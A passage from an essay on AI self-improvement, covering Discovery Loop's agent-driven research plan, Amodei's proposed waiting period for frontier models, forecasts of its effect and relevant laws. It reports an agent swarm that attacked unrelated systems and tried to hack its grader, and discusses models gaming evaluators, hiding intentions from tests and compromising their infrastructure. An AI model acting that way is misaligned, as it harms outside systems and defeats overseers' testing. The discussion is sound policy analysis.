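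They may well do both. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best experts on TasteVal, and a more efficient training method also reduces the computing needed for the next experiment. But a laboratory still has to test its best ideas on large models, and as software improves, it usually trains more capable models on the same chips instead of using fewer chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyzed the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because the data were so limited, the result depended on the choice of model. In their basic analysis, researchers could largely substitute for computing. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the two became complements, so adding researchers without adding chips helped little.

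Recursive's spending suggests it does not expect clever software to replace chips. Its $410 million agreement with Amazon's cloud business equals 63% of the money it raised. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 5,200 chips running constantly for three years. A chip shortage could greatly slow self-improvement without stopping it, because the companies keep buying more chips.

### When improvement outruns testing

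Suppose a laboratory needs three months to test a new model thoroughly. If it trains one every six months, it can finish testing each model before relying on it. But if AI cuts the interval to two months, the next model arrives before the tests are done, and the model still being tested may already have helped build it. A hidden fault, such as a tendency to game evaluators, could then affect several generations before anyone noticed.

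Amodei's September essay is largely about his fear that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. He cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worries that a more capable one with similar motives could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

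This applies directly to Discovery Loop's plan, because a grader is an evaluator and the company wants very large numbers of agents to pursue high scores. The danger depends on how capable the agents are and what they can access, not on the company's size.

Amodei proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

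### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

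Amodei wants to draw a line within a wide range of activities. Companies have long used AI to speed up calculations on their chips or write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. AI can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon, and he believes no company should allow it.

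Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement.

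A 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because Anthropic can keep using older models. If a new model would make research 25% faster, Anthropic would get 11.2 days' worth of the new model's work done during the wait and lose 2.8 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 18 days. The loss grows as models improve. If the new model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose a week during the 14-day wait.

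In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the effect. Fourteen-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These figures are very uncertain, and those for the 60-to-90-day waits assume that the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

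Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods but thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. That is a fair criticism of the company's willingness to slow down for safety, but a laboratory that waits alone may fall behind those that don't. This is a good reason to want a law. OpenAI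 has echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

The 14-day experiment is too short for much additional testing. It is mainly useful as practice, because Anthropic will have to decide which models count as an advance and which research counts as improving capabilities, and a later law would need the same definitions.

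### The case for going faster

Slower research also has a downside. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Discovery Loop similarly promises to bring the benefits of science to the world much faster. If the promise is realistic, more people could die with each month of delay.

But a waiting period would delay most of these benefits very little. Rentosertib will probably take ten or eleven years from the search for a target to approval, and even a full 90-day delay would add only 2% to that. Chemists could also keep using the latest model to design drugs, because the wait would apply to research on more capable AI. A long pause, however, could deny medicine several generations of better tools.

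Supporters of faster research can also argue that it includes safety research. Anthropic's commitment allows this, since it restricts only work aimed at improving capabilities. Some safety problems suit an automated loop. For example, one of TasteVal's tasks was to make models resist malicious instructions, and researchers can score that resistance by attacking the finished model.

It is much harder to score whether a model is hiding its intentions, since a model that hides them well would pass the test. Automated research could therefore speed up capabilities, which usually have clear scores, more than the most important safety work. Lifland doubts that using AI for safety research will solve the problem within a year or two. Faster research answers the safety objection only if a company gives safety a definite share of its agents and chips and waits for the results before using a more capable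 model.

### What Discovery Loop has said about safety

Discovery Loop says on its launch website that it wants its AI to be a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". Neither the website nor Dean's December announcement describes any safety tests, limits on what the agents may do, or conditions under which the company would stop a loop.

A company this young may have internal rules it has not made public. Dean writes that the company's software gives it "complete control over how experiments and code changes are authored". That control would make it easier to record what every agent does and to cut off one that misbehaves. But he presents it as a way to improve the company's systems, not as a safety measure. OpenAI's shutdown in July also shows that agents can compromise the infrastructure they run on.

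Discovery Loop could reassure outsiders without revealing research secrets by stating whether its agents have internet access, who can change an evaluator, and what would make the company halt its experiments. Its status as a public benefit corporation doesn't require it to publish any of this.

### Hinton's investment

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

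Dean's announcement lists Hinton first among the individual investors but doesn't explain why he invested. Hinton may trust the founders, several of whom he worked with for years, or hope their systems will help medicine, a benefit of AI he has often praised. The investment does not clearly contradict the statement he signed, because Discovery Loop, unlike Recursive, has not said that it aims to build superintelligence, though that difference might not matter much if its plan fully succeeded.

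Hinton's name on the list is weak evidence that the company is safe. A small shareholder has little power over how a company runs its experiments, and the announcement mentions no role for him in overseeing them.

### Laws that might apply

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Discovery Loop could afford to train such a model. A high-end chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is $210 million, or about a sixth of the seed round. With 10,000 chips, training would take nine and a half months.

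The company would then have to publish a report when it released the model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. But the law's heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Discovery Loop has no known revenue. The threshold of 10^26 calculations applies to each model separately, so a company could use far more than that on thousands of small experiments without coming under the law.

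The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 calculations, for the models it considers most likely to pose large-scale risks, and sets no minimum revenue. Most of its duties begin when a company offers a model on the European market, so they would not apply to a system that Discovery Loop used only for its own research.

Amodei's waiting period might also not affect Discovery Loop. The company plans to use frontier models, but if it rents them from larger laboratories, it will usually get them after those laboratories have tested them and used them internally, and the 60 to 90 days could be over by then. The rule would affect Discovery Loop directly if the company trained its own frontier model, or if lawmakers wrote the rule to cover everyone who uses a new model for AI research.

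The essay is only an outline for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports its further points that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Ordinary liability has no size threshold. If Discovery Loop failed to take reasonable care and its agents broke into another company's systems as a result, the victim could already sue.
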